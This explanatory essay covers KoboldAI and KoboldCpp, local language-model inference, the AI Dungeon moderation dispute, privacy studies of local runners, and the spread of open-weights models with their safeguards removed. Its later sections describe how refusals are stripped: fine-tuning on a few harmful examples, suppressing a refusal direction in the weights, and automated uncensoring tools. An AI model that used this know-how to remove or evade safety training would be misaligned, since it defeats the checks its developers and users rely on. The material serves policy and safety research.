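# KoboldAI, Locally Run Language Models and the Open-Weights Safety Debate

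## Where KoboldAI came from and how a model runs on a home computer

KoboldAI is a volunteer community that makes free software for running language models on personal computers, as well as models trained to write fiction. Its first program, also called KoboldAI, appeared in May 2021 as a browser-based tool for writing stories and playing text adventures. The community now directs newcomers to a successor, KoboldCpp.

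A language model continues text. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. A model has open weights when anyone can download those numbers, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A hosted model stays on a company's servers, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Running a trained model is called inference, and local inference means running it on hardware the user controls.

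Whether a model is hosted or run locally matters for safety because it determines who can intervene. A company that hosts a model can read what people type, block requests, and change or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Supporters of open weights cite communities like KoboldAI as examples of the privacy and control users gain, while critics cite them because users can remove a model's safeguards and developers can't recall the copies. KoboldAI's early history is connected to a dispute over a hosted model that helps illustrate both sides' concerns.

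### The AI Dungeon affair

In December 2019 Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. The game had more than a million players within two months, according to Utah Business. The first version ran on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released openly. In July 2020 Latitude added the much stronger GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service. OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

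OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system had found players whose prompts led the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude gives a different order of events in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to players, saying that it noticed such stories among those players were publishing and brought the matter to OpenAI. In both accounts, OpenAI set the terms. Latitude says it had to either build its own filter quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would have banned all sex and fantasy violence, and that it faced a real risk of losing the service.

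Latitude switched on its own filter on April 26 without telling players, and explained it in a blog post the next day. The filter blocked a lot of harmless text. Mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set off a warning. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, a player whose character was a mother described being unable to hug the character's children goodbye before work.

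Users also objected to the blog post's statement that Latitude's staff would review stories the filter flagged, including private ones, and might read the same user's other stories if a flag looked correct. Nick Walton, the chief executive, told Vice that this happened in "very few cases". Latitude later said that OpenAI's terms had required it to review stories by hand.

Around the same time, a security researcher using the name AetherDevSecOps disclosed a flaw that had exposed the stories stored in the game. The researcher estimated from that data that about half of the stories were marked NSFW ("not safe for work", meaning adult) and about a third were sexually explicit. Wired reported what appears to be the same analysis in more detail. Players had created several hundred thousand adventures over four days in April, and 31 percent of a sample of 188,000 contained words suggesting explicit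 sex. A word search over four days of play is a rough measure, but it gives an idea of what Latitude's reviewers could come across and why players who did not mind the ban itself objected to having their stories read.

Latitude's first filter also banned players automatically, and the company later admitted that some of those bans were mistakes. Other players lost their accounts over passages that the model had written unprompted. Latitude had fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it behaved like a game master, and community members found unsafe material in those examples. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had learned from unsafe data too.

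Then, on May 27, 2021, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* gives Latitude's account. The company traced the excerpts to Taskup, a firm it had never hired. OpenAI investigated and found that its data-labelling vendor was using Taskup, and that one Taskup contractor had posted the text. The contractor was labelling passages to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI passed on the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission.

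The contractor also claimed to have details that could identify one player, but these never became public. Latitude delayed telling its players, partly on legal advice and partly because OpenAI had to approve its public statements. A private story could therefore pass from Latitude to OpenAI, then to a vendor, the vendor's subcontractor and one of the subcontractor's workers, even though the player had dealt only with Latitude.

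Latitude ended manual moderation in August 2021 and later changed its main AI supplier. Its current promises, in AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, are much closer to what players had asked for. The company does not moderate unpublished single-player stories, and no person reviews them. A filter still stops the model from producing text that promotes the sexual exploitation of children, but Latitude does not penalize players who trigger it. Latitude encrypts stored stories but has to decrypt the parts the model needs, because a model cannot work on encrypted text. Players still have to trust the company to keep its word, as they did before April 2021.

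### Did the affair create KoboldAI?

Many players left AI Dungeon, but nobody seems to have counted where they went. A Utah Business writer watched the Discord server of NovelAI, a new competitor building on the open GPT-Neo model, grow from nothing to over 6,000 members in a few days. NovelAI had not yet released its first test version, so the figure measures interest more than migration. One forum commenter, who had installed KoboldAI at home, had the impression that most people moved to NovelAI, KoboldAI or a similar service called HoloAI. The founder of a volunteer network on which people run models for each other, dbzer0, likewise recalled in its launch post, *The KoboldAI Horde*, that AI Dungeon's troubles had left many people "without a home", but neither writer gave a number for KoboldAI.

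The "Initial Upload" in KoboldAI's code history is from May 2, 2021, six days after Latitude's filter went live, but the timing doesn't establish that the filter prompted the program. The developer's notes in KoboldAI (2021) don't mention the filter, and they give a different purpose, which was to offer something smoother than the command-line programs then available for playing with language models. The developer was releasing the program once its main conveniences had been "roughed in", so at least some of the work came before the upload.

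By May 14, though, the program could import a player's saved AI Dungeon adventures, using a tool that another hobbyist had written for downloading them. So within two weeks of the release, the developer clearly had departing AI Dungeon players in mind. No documentation shows whether the affair prompted the project.

### From KoboldAI to KoboldCpp

The original KoboldAI ran a small server on the user's computer and displayed its interface in a web browser. It could run a model slowly on the computer's main processor or much faster on a graphics card. It was never purely a local program. Its instructions of May 22, 2021 also cover InferKit, a paid service, and a free way to run GPT-Neo on Google's machines for people whose graphics card had less than 8 GB of memory. An update that day added a connection to OpenAI. Using KoboldAI therefore doesn't necessarily mean running a model locally, and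 local and remote use differ greatly in privacy.

The program had modes for text adventures, chat and novels. In the novel mode, the writer and the model took turns. How well each mode worked depended on the model, and community members made their own by fine-tuning general-purpose, open-weights models on fiction. They mainly started with GPT-Neo and GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and OPT, from Meta. None of these had been given safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so the community had no refusals to remove.

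KoboldAI's catalogue included models for different kinds of fiction. Janeway was GPT-J trained further on about 2,210 ebooks, mostly science fiction and fantasy. Erebus, which the community called its flagship adult model, was trained on large collections of erotic stories. Adventure imitated AI Dungeon.

The later Spring Dragon model was an attempt to recreate Dragon, AI Dungeon's GPT-3 model. According to KoboldAI, the hobbyist who made Spring Dragon trained it on a file of text adventures that came with AI Dungeon's original public code, the same file Latitude had used to train Dragon. If that is right, Spring Dragon may have been trained on some of the unsafe material that Latitude later had to remove from its training data.

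KoboldAI's original program was awkward to install. It needed roughly 20 GB of disk space before the user had downloaded a model, and its many Python components often clashed with other software. In March 2023 a developer called Concedo released an alternative called llamacpp-for-kobold, soon renamed KoboldCpp. It combined KoboldAI's interface with llama.cpp, an open-source engine for running compressed models on ordinary computers. According to an early description from KoboldCpp, the whole package was around 10 MB, not counting the model. KoboldAI has since called its original program outdated and behind in the models it supports.

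KoboldCpp is in active development. Version 1.126 came out on December 5, 2026, according to *koboldcpp v1.126公開* (2026) from Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that follows local AI software and has logged 140 versions of the program. It was the fifth numbered release since late September and added support for new models, including Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B. Beyond fiction, the software now generates images, speech, music and video, and since the autumn its developers have been building agent functions, which let a model use outside tools. For security reasons, the new version no longer fetches the configuration files for such tools from web addresses, so users must save them to disk first.

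### From download to generated text

A user first downloads the program, KoboldCpp, and a model. KoboldCpp comes in several builds, including ones for Nvidia graphics cards, computers without an Nvidia card, older machines and recent Macs. The model comes as a GGUF file, which contains the parameters, vocabulary and settings that the engine needs. Most GGUF files are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. KoboldAI advises users to search there for the model's name plus "GGUF" and pick the file size that best fits their hardware, since uploaders usually offer the same model in several sizes. After the downloads, text generation works without an internet connection.

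The user then opens the file in KoboldCpp, which reads the parameters into memory. KoboldCpp runs fastest when all the parameters fit in the graphics card's memory. If they do not, it can keep some in the computer's main memory and run more slowly.

Once the model has loaded, the user opens the interface in a browser at an address beginning with "localhost", the name for the user's own computer. The page looks like a website, but that computer is serving it. The user types a prompt, perhaps the opening of a story.

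The engine breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through the model to get a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches the length the user has set. A hosted model generates text in the same way, but on a home computer the user chooses the model and the settings, and no company's filter screens the prompt or the answer unless the user installs one.

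### How much memory a model needs

What a home computer can run depends mostly on the size of the model file, which follows from a simple formula:

file size in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits per parameter. A model with 9 billion parameters then takes 9 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 18 billion bytes, or 18 GB, which is more than most home graphics cards hold. Quantization reduces the size by storing each parameter in fewer bits.

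With 4 bits, for instance, a parameter can take only 16 values. To limit the loss of accuracy, the software divides the parameters into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block, so that the 16 values cover the range of that block's parameters. The scaling factors also take up space, so in a simple scheme with 32 parameters and one 16-bit factor per block, each block takes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per parameter. Many files also keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

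This is why files with "Q4" in their names use more than 4 bits per parameter. The Q4_K_M version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B in *Qwen3.5 9B GGUF Quant Lab* is 5.63 GB, and solving the formula for bits gives 5.63 × 8 ÷ 9, or about 5. Tin Nguyen Lab's *Qwen3.5 9B GGUF* redistributes another Q4_K_M file, which is 5.68 GB. Either file fits on an 8 GB graphics card and leaves some memory free. The engine needs that memory for its working data on the text so far, and this data grows as the story gets longer.

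Quality drops slightly at first and then abruptly. The table gives the Quant Lab's test scores for four versions of the model. Sizes are converted to gigabytes, and bits per parameter are calculated from the formula.

| Version | File size | Bits per parameter | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q5_K_M | 6.47 GB | 5.7 | 68.2% |
| Q4_K_M | 5.63 GB | 5.0 | 68.4% |
| Q3_K_M | 4.62 GB | 4.1 | 63.0% |
| Q2_K | 3.83 GB | 3.4 | 28.6% |

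The second version shows no measurable loss compared with the first. The smallest file is less than 2 GB smaller than the Q4_K_M version but loses more than half of the score. These are one tester's results for one model, but they fit KoboldAI's advice that newcomers start with a Q4 file.

Even when quantized, the largest open models need more memory than an ordinary home computer has. The biggest Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion parameters, and Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, says it needs 180 GB of memory in the most compressed version and 810 GB at full precision. A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB. The "A17B" in the model's full name means it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes it faster, but it still needs access to the rest. When a model is too big for memory, llama.cpp can read parts of it from disk as it runs,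 but this is considerably slower.

Enthusiasts can also get around the limit by pooling the graphics cards of several computers on a network, using a function that KoboldCpp's developers added in 2026. Anyone can rent a server, though the model then runs on someone else's machine. Most people who run an open model at home use a compressed one with between a few billion and a few tens of billions of parameters. Test results for the largest open models are therefore a poor guide to what a typical KoboldCpp user can do.

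## What local running does for privacy and user control

People who run models at home say it gives them privacy and control. They can mean that no company reads what they write, that no company can change or withdraw the model, or that they decide what the model may write. AI Dungeon's players had none of these assurances in 2021. Once a model has been downloaded, a company can do almost nothing to change or withdraw that copy. Privacy also depends on the software around the model and on who else can connect to it, and control over what the model may write depends on which model the user picks.

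### Why people run their own models

Users' own reasons for running models locally are easiest to see in a neighbouring community, r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running open models at home. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 of its posts, dated March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic and selected the most-discussed threads on relevant topics. They report analysing 134 posts and 2,270 comments, though another passage gives the sample as 124 posts. One researcher labelled all the remarks by theme and discussed the themes with the rest of the team.

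This method can show which reasons members gave, but not how common any view was, even on the forum. The results also may not apply to KoboldAI users. The two communities overlap, and the sample includes a thread about a KoboldCpp release, but many forum members use models for programming or business rather than fiction.

Some members wanted a model that behaved the same way every day. One complained that updates to ChatGPT had repeatedly broken prompts that used to work. Others, including one who worked on a tool for therapy patients, had text they didn't want to send to a company. The researchers labelled 129 remarks as about privacy and 34 as about censorship, but they had chosen which threads to study, so these totals can't be used to rank members' motives.

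Members also liked being able to experiment without paying for each request. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, excluding the price of the hardware, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted service. Another included the hardware and worked out that an Apple laptop would have to run a small model nonstop for six years to pay for itself. Local running is therefore cheap mainly for people who already own a suitable computer.

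Members also called the filters on hosted models paternalistic, and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Some used uncensored models, altered to no longer refuse requests, for horror stories and erotic role-play.

Their main complaints were that the software was hard to install and that open models were generally weaker than the best hosted ones. A Finnish speaker knew of only one open model that was good at Finnish, and it had over 300 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer. These comments are almost two years old or older, so they are a poor guide to current models. Some members used both kinds, with local models for sensitive work and ChatGPT for quick answers.

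Members argued that restricting open models would not solve the problem of misuse, because scammers and other bad actors would exist anyway. Some saw AI safety rules as a way for large companies to shut out competitors. Others predicted that if trusted sites such as Hugging Face had to remove models, people would download them from riskier places. One view was that companies made legislation harder by releasing weights, because "enforcement becomes pointless" once copies are in circulation.

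Lee and colleagues conclude that members saw little risk in misuse, but they counted 14 remarks that treat the risk as high and 14 that treat it as low. Their example of a high-risk remark, however, is about companies selling AI companions. The members' main argument is that bad actors will always exist. Even if that is true, open models could still help them do more harm.

### How far the user's control goes

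A developer can't change a downloaded model, so it stays the same until the user replaces it. Users of hosted companions lack this protection. WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) reports that the company behind Replika, a companion app, upset its users by changing the chatbots' personalities.

The programs that open the model file do change, however. Members of r/LocalLLaMA complained that new versions of some programs no longer worked with their older model files, and they backed the GGUF format partly because they hoped it would end this problem. KoboldCpp still opens several older formats, according to KoboldAI's *KoboldCpp*. A user can also keep an old version of the program, but will miss later security fixes.

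Besides avoiding a company's filter, people who run a model locally can directly shape what it writes. In KoboldCpp's interface, the user can edit any part of the model's reply, and the model continues from the edited text. The user can also ban particular words or symbols, or attach a reminder to every prompt to keep the story consistent with its plot.

Running a model locally doesn't change what it learned in training. A model with safety training can refuse a request at home just as it can on a company's server. But a home user can alter the model or switch to another one without anyone's permission.

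### Does the text stay private?

KoboldAI tells users that KoboldCpp doesn't send their text anywhere. The interface keeps stories in the browser. The program also displays text in a console window, which clears when the program closes, and users can turn this display off. The "Share" button packs the whole story into a very long link instead of uploading it, so anyone who gets the link can read the story. The source code is public, so outsiders can check these claims.

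Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested whether prompts stay confidential when the model runs on the user's own machine. They studied llama.cpp, which KoboldCpp builds on, and two other popular programs for running models, LM Studio and Ollama, but not KoboldCpp itself. They put a unique random code in each prompt and searched for it in places where it should no longer have been. They looked for failures when the program loads a model, in its memory, in the files it stores, and between different people using the same server.

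Loading a model file is risky because the file comes from a stranger, and a badly formed one might crash the program or take control of it. The researchers made damaged GGUF files by hand and also ran an automated test that tried more than 12 million variations in 24 hours. The program rejected every damaged file and never crashed. These results are reassuring but don't prove the program is safe, since other researchers had already found flaws in how llama.cpp reads model files.

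The results for memory were much worse. After the model had answered, 13 or 14 readable copies of each prompt remained in the program's memory. When 12 users took turns on the same running program, the researchers recovered text from 11 of them. The program copies a prompt several times while preparing it for the model, then releases the memory without wiping it. A patch that wiped some of these areas reduced the copies from 110 to 78 and barely affected speed, but the researchers could still recover text from the same number of users.

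An attacker needs software running under the user's account to exploit the leftover text directly, and such software could often open the user's saved stories anyway. The leftover text therefore adds limited risk for someone alone at a home computer. The researchers found none of it in the program's memory areas after shutting the program down.

LM Studio, with its default settings, wrote prompts to an unencrypted log, where the researchers could still read them days later. The logging stopped when they switched off one setting and restarted the program. They found no prompts in the Ollama files they examined. They also monitored network traffic during 205 Ollama sessions and saw no attempt to contact an outside server, nor did they see LM Studio send out any prompts. These findings support the claim that no company receives the text users enter in these two programs, although the text can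 remain on the user's computer after use.

The most serious flaw affected people sharing a llama.cpp server. When an optional feature for saving conversations was on, one user could load another user's saved conversation, even though each had a separate access key. This worked in all 200 trials, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the other user's secret. Users could also tell from the server's response time whether someone had already sent text that began a particular way. Neither problem matters on a computer that only one person can access.

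These results don't necessarily apply to KoboldCpp. It uses llama.cpp's engine but adds its own server and interface, which control what the program logs, saves and shares. KoboldCpp might do better or worse than the programs in the study, and finding out would require running the same test on it, because KoboldAI's own description of its privacy isn't enough.

### When other people can reach the computer

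Programs like these run as small servers that their owners can open to other devices, and some owners leave them open to everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues used a search engine for internet-connected devices to count 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone could reach on July 4, 2026. In May, CSO Online (2026) had reported more than 300,000 for Ollama alone. The two Ollama counts differ so much that both are rough guides at best.

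Being reachable makes a server's other weaknesses more dangerous, though it doesn't mean the server is leaking prompts. The higher figure came from a report on a flaw in Ollama that let outsiders read parts of the program's memory, including users' messages, without logging in. If a server is reachable, a stranger might be able to use such a flaw to read leftover text that otherwise only software on the same computer could reach.

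An earlier investigation by the security company UpGuard (2025) found about 400 llama.cpp servers on the public internet in March 2025, and 117 of them let anyone read recent prompts. Most of the 117 exposed nothing sensitive, as 50 showed the same standard test question and 44 showed no prompt. But three exposed prompts from long erotic role-plays.

UpGuard checked two of these servers once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios. Five scenarios contained sexual content about fictional children. The messages included no usernames or personal details. UpGuard's research director told WIRED that the servers probably belonged to small operations, possibly individuals. The owners had left on a debugging feature that llama.cpp's developers strongly advise against using on public servers.

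UpGuard couldn't tell who was typing. Some of the characters may have come from companion websites, whose users may not have known that their words were going to a badly configured server. A model is local only to the person who controls the computer. Anyone else is using a hosted model and has to trust that person, even if the owner thinks of the model as local.

KoboldCpp users can open the program to other devices at home, create a public link to it, or let several people use it at once. KoboldCpp can also store stories on the host computer so that people can open them from elsewhere, with an optional password.

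Many people connect KoboldCpp to a separate role-play interface such as SillyTavern, which brings its own risks. SillyTavern's *Multi-user mode* says the program keeps chat histories in plain text on its server. The developers tell users not to run SillyTavern on a public server or with people they don't trust.

### The AI Horde

Some KoboldAI users let strangers run models on their computers through the AI Horde, which began as the KoboldAI Horde. The network passes each request to a volunteer whose computer is available and can run the right model. Volunteers earn points called kudos, which move their own requests up the queue. According to AI Horde's *What is the AI-Horde?*, users can't buy kudos, and anyone can use the network anonymously for free. KoboldCpp includes the software needed to volunteer.

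The Horde's founder, dbzer0, started it as mutual aid for people without powerful graphics cards, and was open that they would give up some privacy. The network encrypted text in transit and did not store it, but volunteers could read the prompts that reached their machines without knowing who had written them. The founder thought this might be a "deal breaker" for people writing explicit stories or using real names and places.

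According to SillyTavern, the standard software doesn't show volunteers the text, but a volunteer can alter the software to record prompts and replies. SillyTavern users can limit their requests to established volunteers, but those volunteers could still be using altered software. Under AI Horde's *Privacy Policy* (2024), volunteers receive prompts without personal details, but the service may collect users' IP addresses and the prompts they use to make images. The Horde's privacy is closer to that of a hosted service than a home computer, except that an unknown volunteer handles the request.

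The Horde, which generates images as well as text, also has a filter that users can't switch off. Its founder banned sexual images of children from the start, and dbzer0's *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion* describes how the founder automated that ban. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material, and Stable Diffusion is an open-weights image model.) The first filter searched prompts for suspicious words, but people kept getting around it with misspellings and other languages.

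The founder therefore added a second check, which runs on the volunteer's computer after it makes an image. Another model estimates how strongly the image matches words associated with children and words associated with sex, and the check blocks the image only if it scores highly on both. Suspicious wording in the prompt makes the check stricter. The AI Horde website still lists both filters.

One commenter objected that fictional images harm no child and that US law covers only images that look real, and proposed letting volunteers choose whether to accept such requests. The founder replied that volunteers would face serious legal risks if someone found the images on their machines. The images also passed through the Horde's own servers, so one volunteer's consent would not have protected the rest of the network. The founder saw the images as a threat to the Horde's existence, and the Horde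 filtered almost nothing else.

The founder then pointed out that the Horde's software is free and that the objector was "free to run a completely uncensored version of it". With this reply, the founder answered the complaint about personal freedom but also conceded that the filter protects the Horde without stopping anyone from making the images elsewhere.

The filter also made mistakes. One volunteer said it had blocked one image out of dozens, even though the prompts had asked only for older women. The volunteer was considering leaving the network, worried that a record now linked their username to child abuse material. AI Dungeon's players had made much the same complaint about a company, but this network was free and run by volunteers who generally opposed filters.

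The Horde is only one network, but its history suggests why moderation returned. Once strangers shared machines, one person's request could put another at legal risk, and the operator had a reason to set rules and a place to enforce them. A private computer has no such operator, which protects a novelist from false accusations and from strangers reading drafts. But it would also have hidden the role-plays about children that UpGuard found, if the servers running them had been closed to the internet.

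## How safeguards are removed and altered copies spread

No operator screens requests on a private computer, so the main safeguard left is whatever the developer trained into the model. Training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its parameters, and anyone who has those parameters can adjust them again through more training or direct editing.

Companies train hosted models to refuse in the same way as downloadable ones, but they also run separate filters that users can't alter, and they can close users' accounts. Some users get round a hosted model's refusals with cleverly worded prompts, or jailbreaks, but the company can block these as it discovers them. When someone removes the refusals from a downloaded model, the change is permanent in that copy and every copy made from it, and the altered model will answer plainly worded requests.

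### Why safety training is easy to undo

Safety training changes a model's responses more than the information stored in it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A model that refuses to explain a dangerous process may still contain the explanation, and a little further training can bring it out. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no training. Researchers had traced refusals to one direction in a model's internal activity, and someone with the weights can suppress it.

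Refusals can also weaken when nobody is trying to remove them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and a chat version of Meta's open-weights Llama 2 on a popular collection of harmless instructions and answers. GPT-4 rated each model's answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5. After fine-tuning, the share with the worst rating rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers suggest that the models may have forgotten part of their safety training, or that training them to be more helpful worked against it.

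Deliberate attempts weakened the safeguards far more. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 gave the worst kind of answer to 50 percent of the requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88.8 percent. The GPT-3.5 attack cost less than $0.20.

The GPT-3.5 Turbo result shows that hosting a model isn't enough to protect it if customers can fine-tune it. OpenAI's checks on training data caught none of the attacks. But when Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the harmless training data, the share of worst-rated answers fell from 31.8 to about 20 percent. A host can require this mixing, test the customer's fine-tuned model and withdraw it, but Meta could do none of this to a downloaded copy of Llama 2.

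Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics problems made Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 substantially less safe, though harmful training had a larger effect. It also presents a way of fine-tuning that preserves much more of the safety training. This could help a hobbyist who wants to keep a model's refusals, but someone who wants to remove them can use another method.

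Developers have proposed many ways to make safeguards harder to remove, but it is hard to tell which work best because, according to *TamperBench* (2026), researchers have tested their defences against different attacks and measured success differently. The project offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weights models.

### What counts as an uncensored model

Strictly speaking, an uncensored model is one that refused harmful requests until someone altered it to comply. Many of KoboldAI's early fiction models don't fit this definition because they never had refusals to remove.

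Studies differ on which models count as uncensored. Lin and colleagues traced how 17,104 models on Hugging Face derived from each other and from particular training data. Software classified 11,598 of them as uncensored, and the researchers confirmed this for all 84 that they checked. But their definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had them. The most downloaded model in their count, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer had released without safeguards.

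Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for terms associated with removing safeguards and found 8,608 repositories, or model pages. The terms included "roleplay", so the total may include fiction models whose makers never removed any refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts only models that someone intentionally altered to weaken their safeguards, so it is the best of the three for estimating how often people remove safeguards.

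### How altered models multiply

10a Labs, an AI security company, searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used search terms in English, Chinese and Japanese and checked the pages of known producers. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected about 30 percent as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies (most of them ready to run on home computers), 547 blends of several models and 178 harmful datasets.

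There were about 2.4 compressed copies per original on average, but they were unevenly spread. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that suits an ordinary graphics card or laptop, made up 41 percent of all entries.

Output rose sharply after a hobbyist automated the removal process in late 2025. Until then, producers needed some knowledge of how language models work internally. They published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

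Automation probably explains much of this increase, but not all of it. The new tool accounted for 54 percent of the 338 originals a month in early 2026. Other or unidentified methods accounted for the remaining 155 or so a month, which is still well above the old average. That average also doesn't show whether the monthly number was already growing during the 22 months it covers.

Altering models and copying them are mostly done by different people. Only 24 percent of the people who altered models also published compressed copies, and 61 percent released just one model. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52 percent of the compressed copies. One of these accounts takes requests from users and has about 3,000 public discussions. Another converts models of every kind, and only 6 percent of its output is uncensored.

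One commercial AI service paid a hobbyist to make an uncensored model, and Hugging Face users then published 73 copies of it.

### What a takedown can achieve

If Hugging Face deletes a producer's account, the compressed copies on other accounts remain. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms. People who have downloaded a model can keep using it or upload it again.

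One of the three largest copying accounts in the 10a Labs data, which had published 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the company finished collecting its data. 10a Labs says the copies persist elsewhere but does not say how many.

Because copying is concentrated in a few large accounts, Hugging Face still has some influence over new copies. Persuading those accounts not to convert uncensored models would affect far more of the supply than pursuing a thousand producers, most of whom release one model. The account that converts everything could leave these models out with barely any change to its work. Others could take over the copying, since much of it is automated, but users might have to wait longer or convert models themselves.

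10a Labs searched the code-sharing website GitHub for applications that use uncensored models. The number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the removal tool appeared, when ready-made models were becoming easier to download and install. This suggests that convenience affects how many people build with uncensored models, although a determined user can manage without it.

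### What people do with them

10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub and classed 411 of them, or 25 percent, as malicious, meaning that they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous, and its results have no category for harmless applications. General chatbots made up 37 percent of the total, while cybersecurity tools and document processing each made up 16 percent. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators.

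Adult role-play and storytelling, the uses closest to KoboldAI's, accounted for 92 applications, or about 6 percent. Most attracted little attention, averaging fewer than four "stars", which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. These figures are weak evidence of how common such fiction is, because someone can write erotic stories without a specialized application by loading an uncensored model into a general program such as KoboldCpp.

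The 10a Labs figures depend on a single AI classifier, and no person checked a sample to see how often it was wrong. They cover only what people published on public Hugging Face and GitHub pages, and don't show how many people used it or whether anyone came to harm.

Sokhansanj tested whether altered models comply with unsafe requests, using 50 requests on subjects such as fraud and election disinformation. In the September 2025 version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, altered models complied with an average of 74.1 percent of the requests and unaltered ones with 18.8 percent. The journal version, published a month later, gives 80.0 and 19.2 percent. The gap is large in both versions, but the test covered only 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. Partial compliance counted as compliance, and one unaltered model complied with 39 percent of the requests.

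Larger models were not consistently more compliant. The second most compliant model was a compressed GGUF version, so compressing a model for home use doesn't restore its refusals. The test did not show whether the answers were correct, or more useful to a criminal than a web search.

Sokhansanj also counted 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories. By comparison, one popular unaltered model had 38.4 million. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one person can download the same model many times.

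Lin and colleagues have more direct evidence of criminal interest. They found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. They also identified 52 web applications running on uncensored models, including one that reportedly had more than 14,000 active users.

The study of cybercrime covers four activities: hacking, writing malicious code, adult role-play and adult storytelling. Some of the role-play involved sexual content about children, but the category also includes fiction about adults of the kind KoboldAI's users write. The totals therefore can't be read as a count of crimes.

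WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, points out that developers can't monitor models that people run on their own computers, so better figures will be hard to get.

### Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

Since users can remove refusals, a developer learns little about the risks of an open release by testing only whether the model refuses. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that testing should include the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI therefore made its own dangerous versions of gpt-oss, its open-weights model family, before releasing it, and kept those versions private.

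In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first trained the larger model to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing, and in hacking exercises. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of over a million dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

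The modified version of gpt-oss generally scored below o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be under its "High" risk threshold. For biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In realistic simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. The modified gpt-oss was somewhat better at biology than the open models OpenAI compared it with, including DeepSeek R1. But OpenAI had not given those models the same extra training, so they could probably have done better too. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what was possible. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release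 the model.

This kind of testing can stop a developer from releasing a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards, but it does not protect the model after release. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited and that better tools could have produced higher scores. Someone may develop those tools after the release, when the developer can no longer recall the weights.

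They also warn that a series of releases could each add only a little risk but together reach a dangerous level. A developer who compares each new model only with the last one could miss this, so they recommend assessing absolute risk as well. The warning has become more pressing since August 2025. TamperBench notes that leading companies have said their hosted models may be crossing dangerous thresholds, and that the best open models are only several months behind.

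### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

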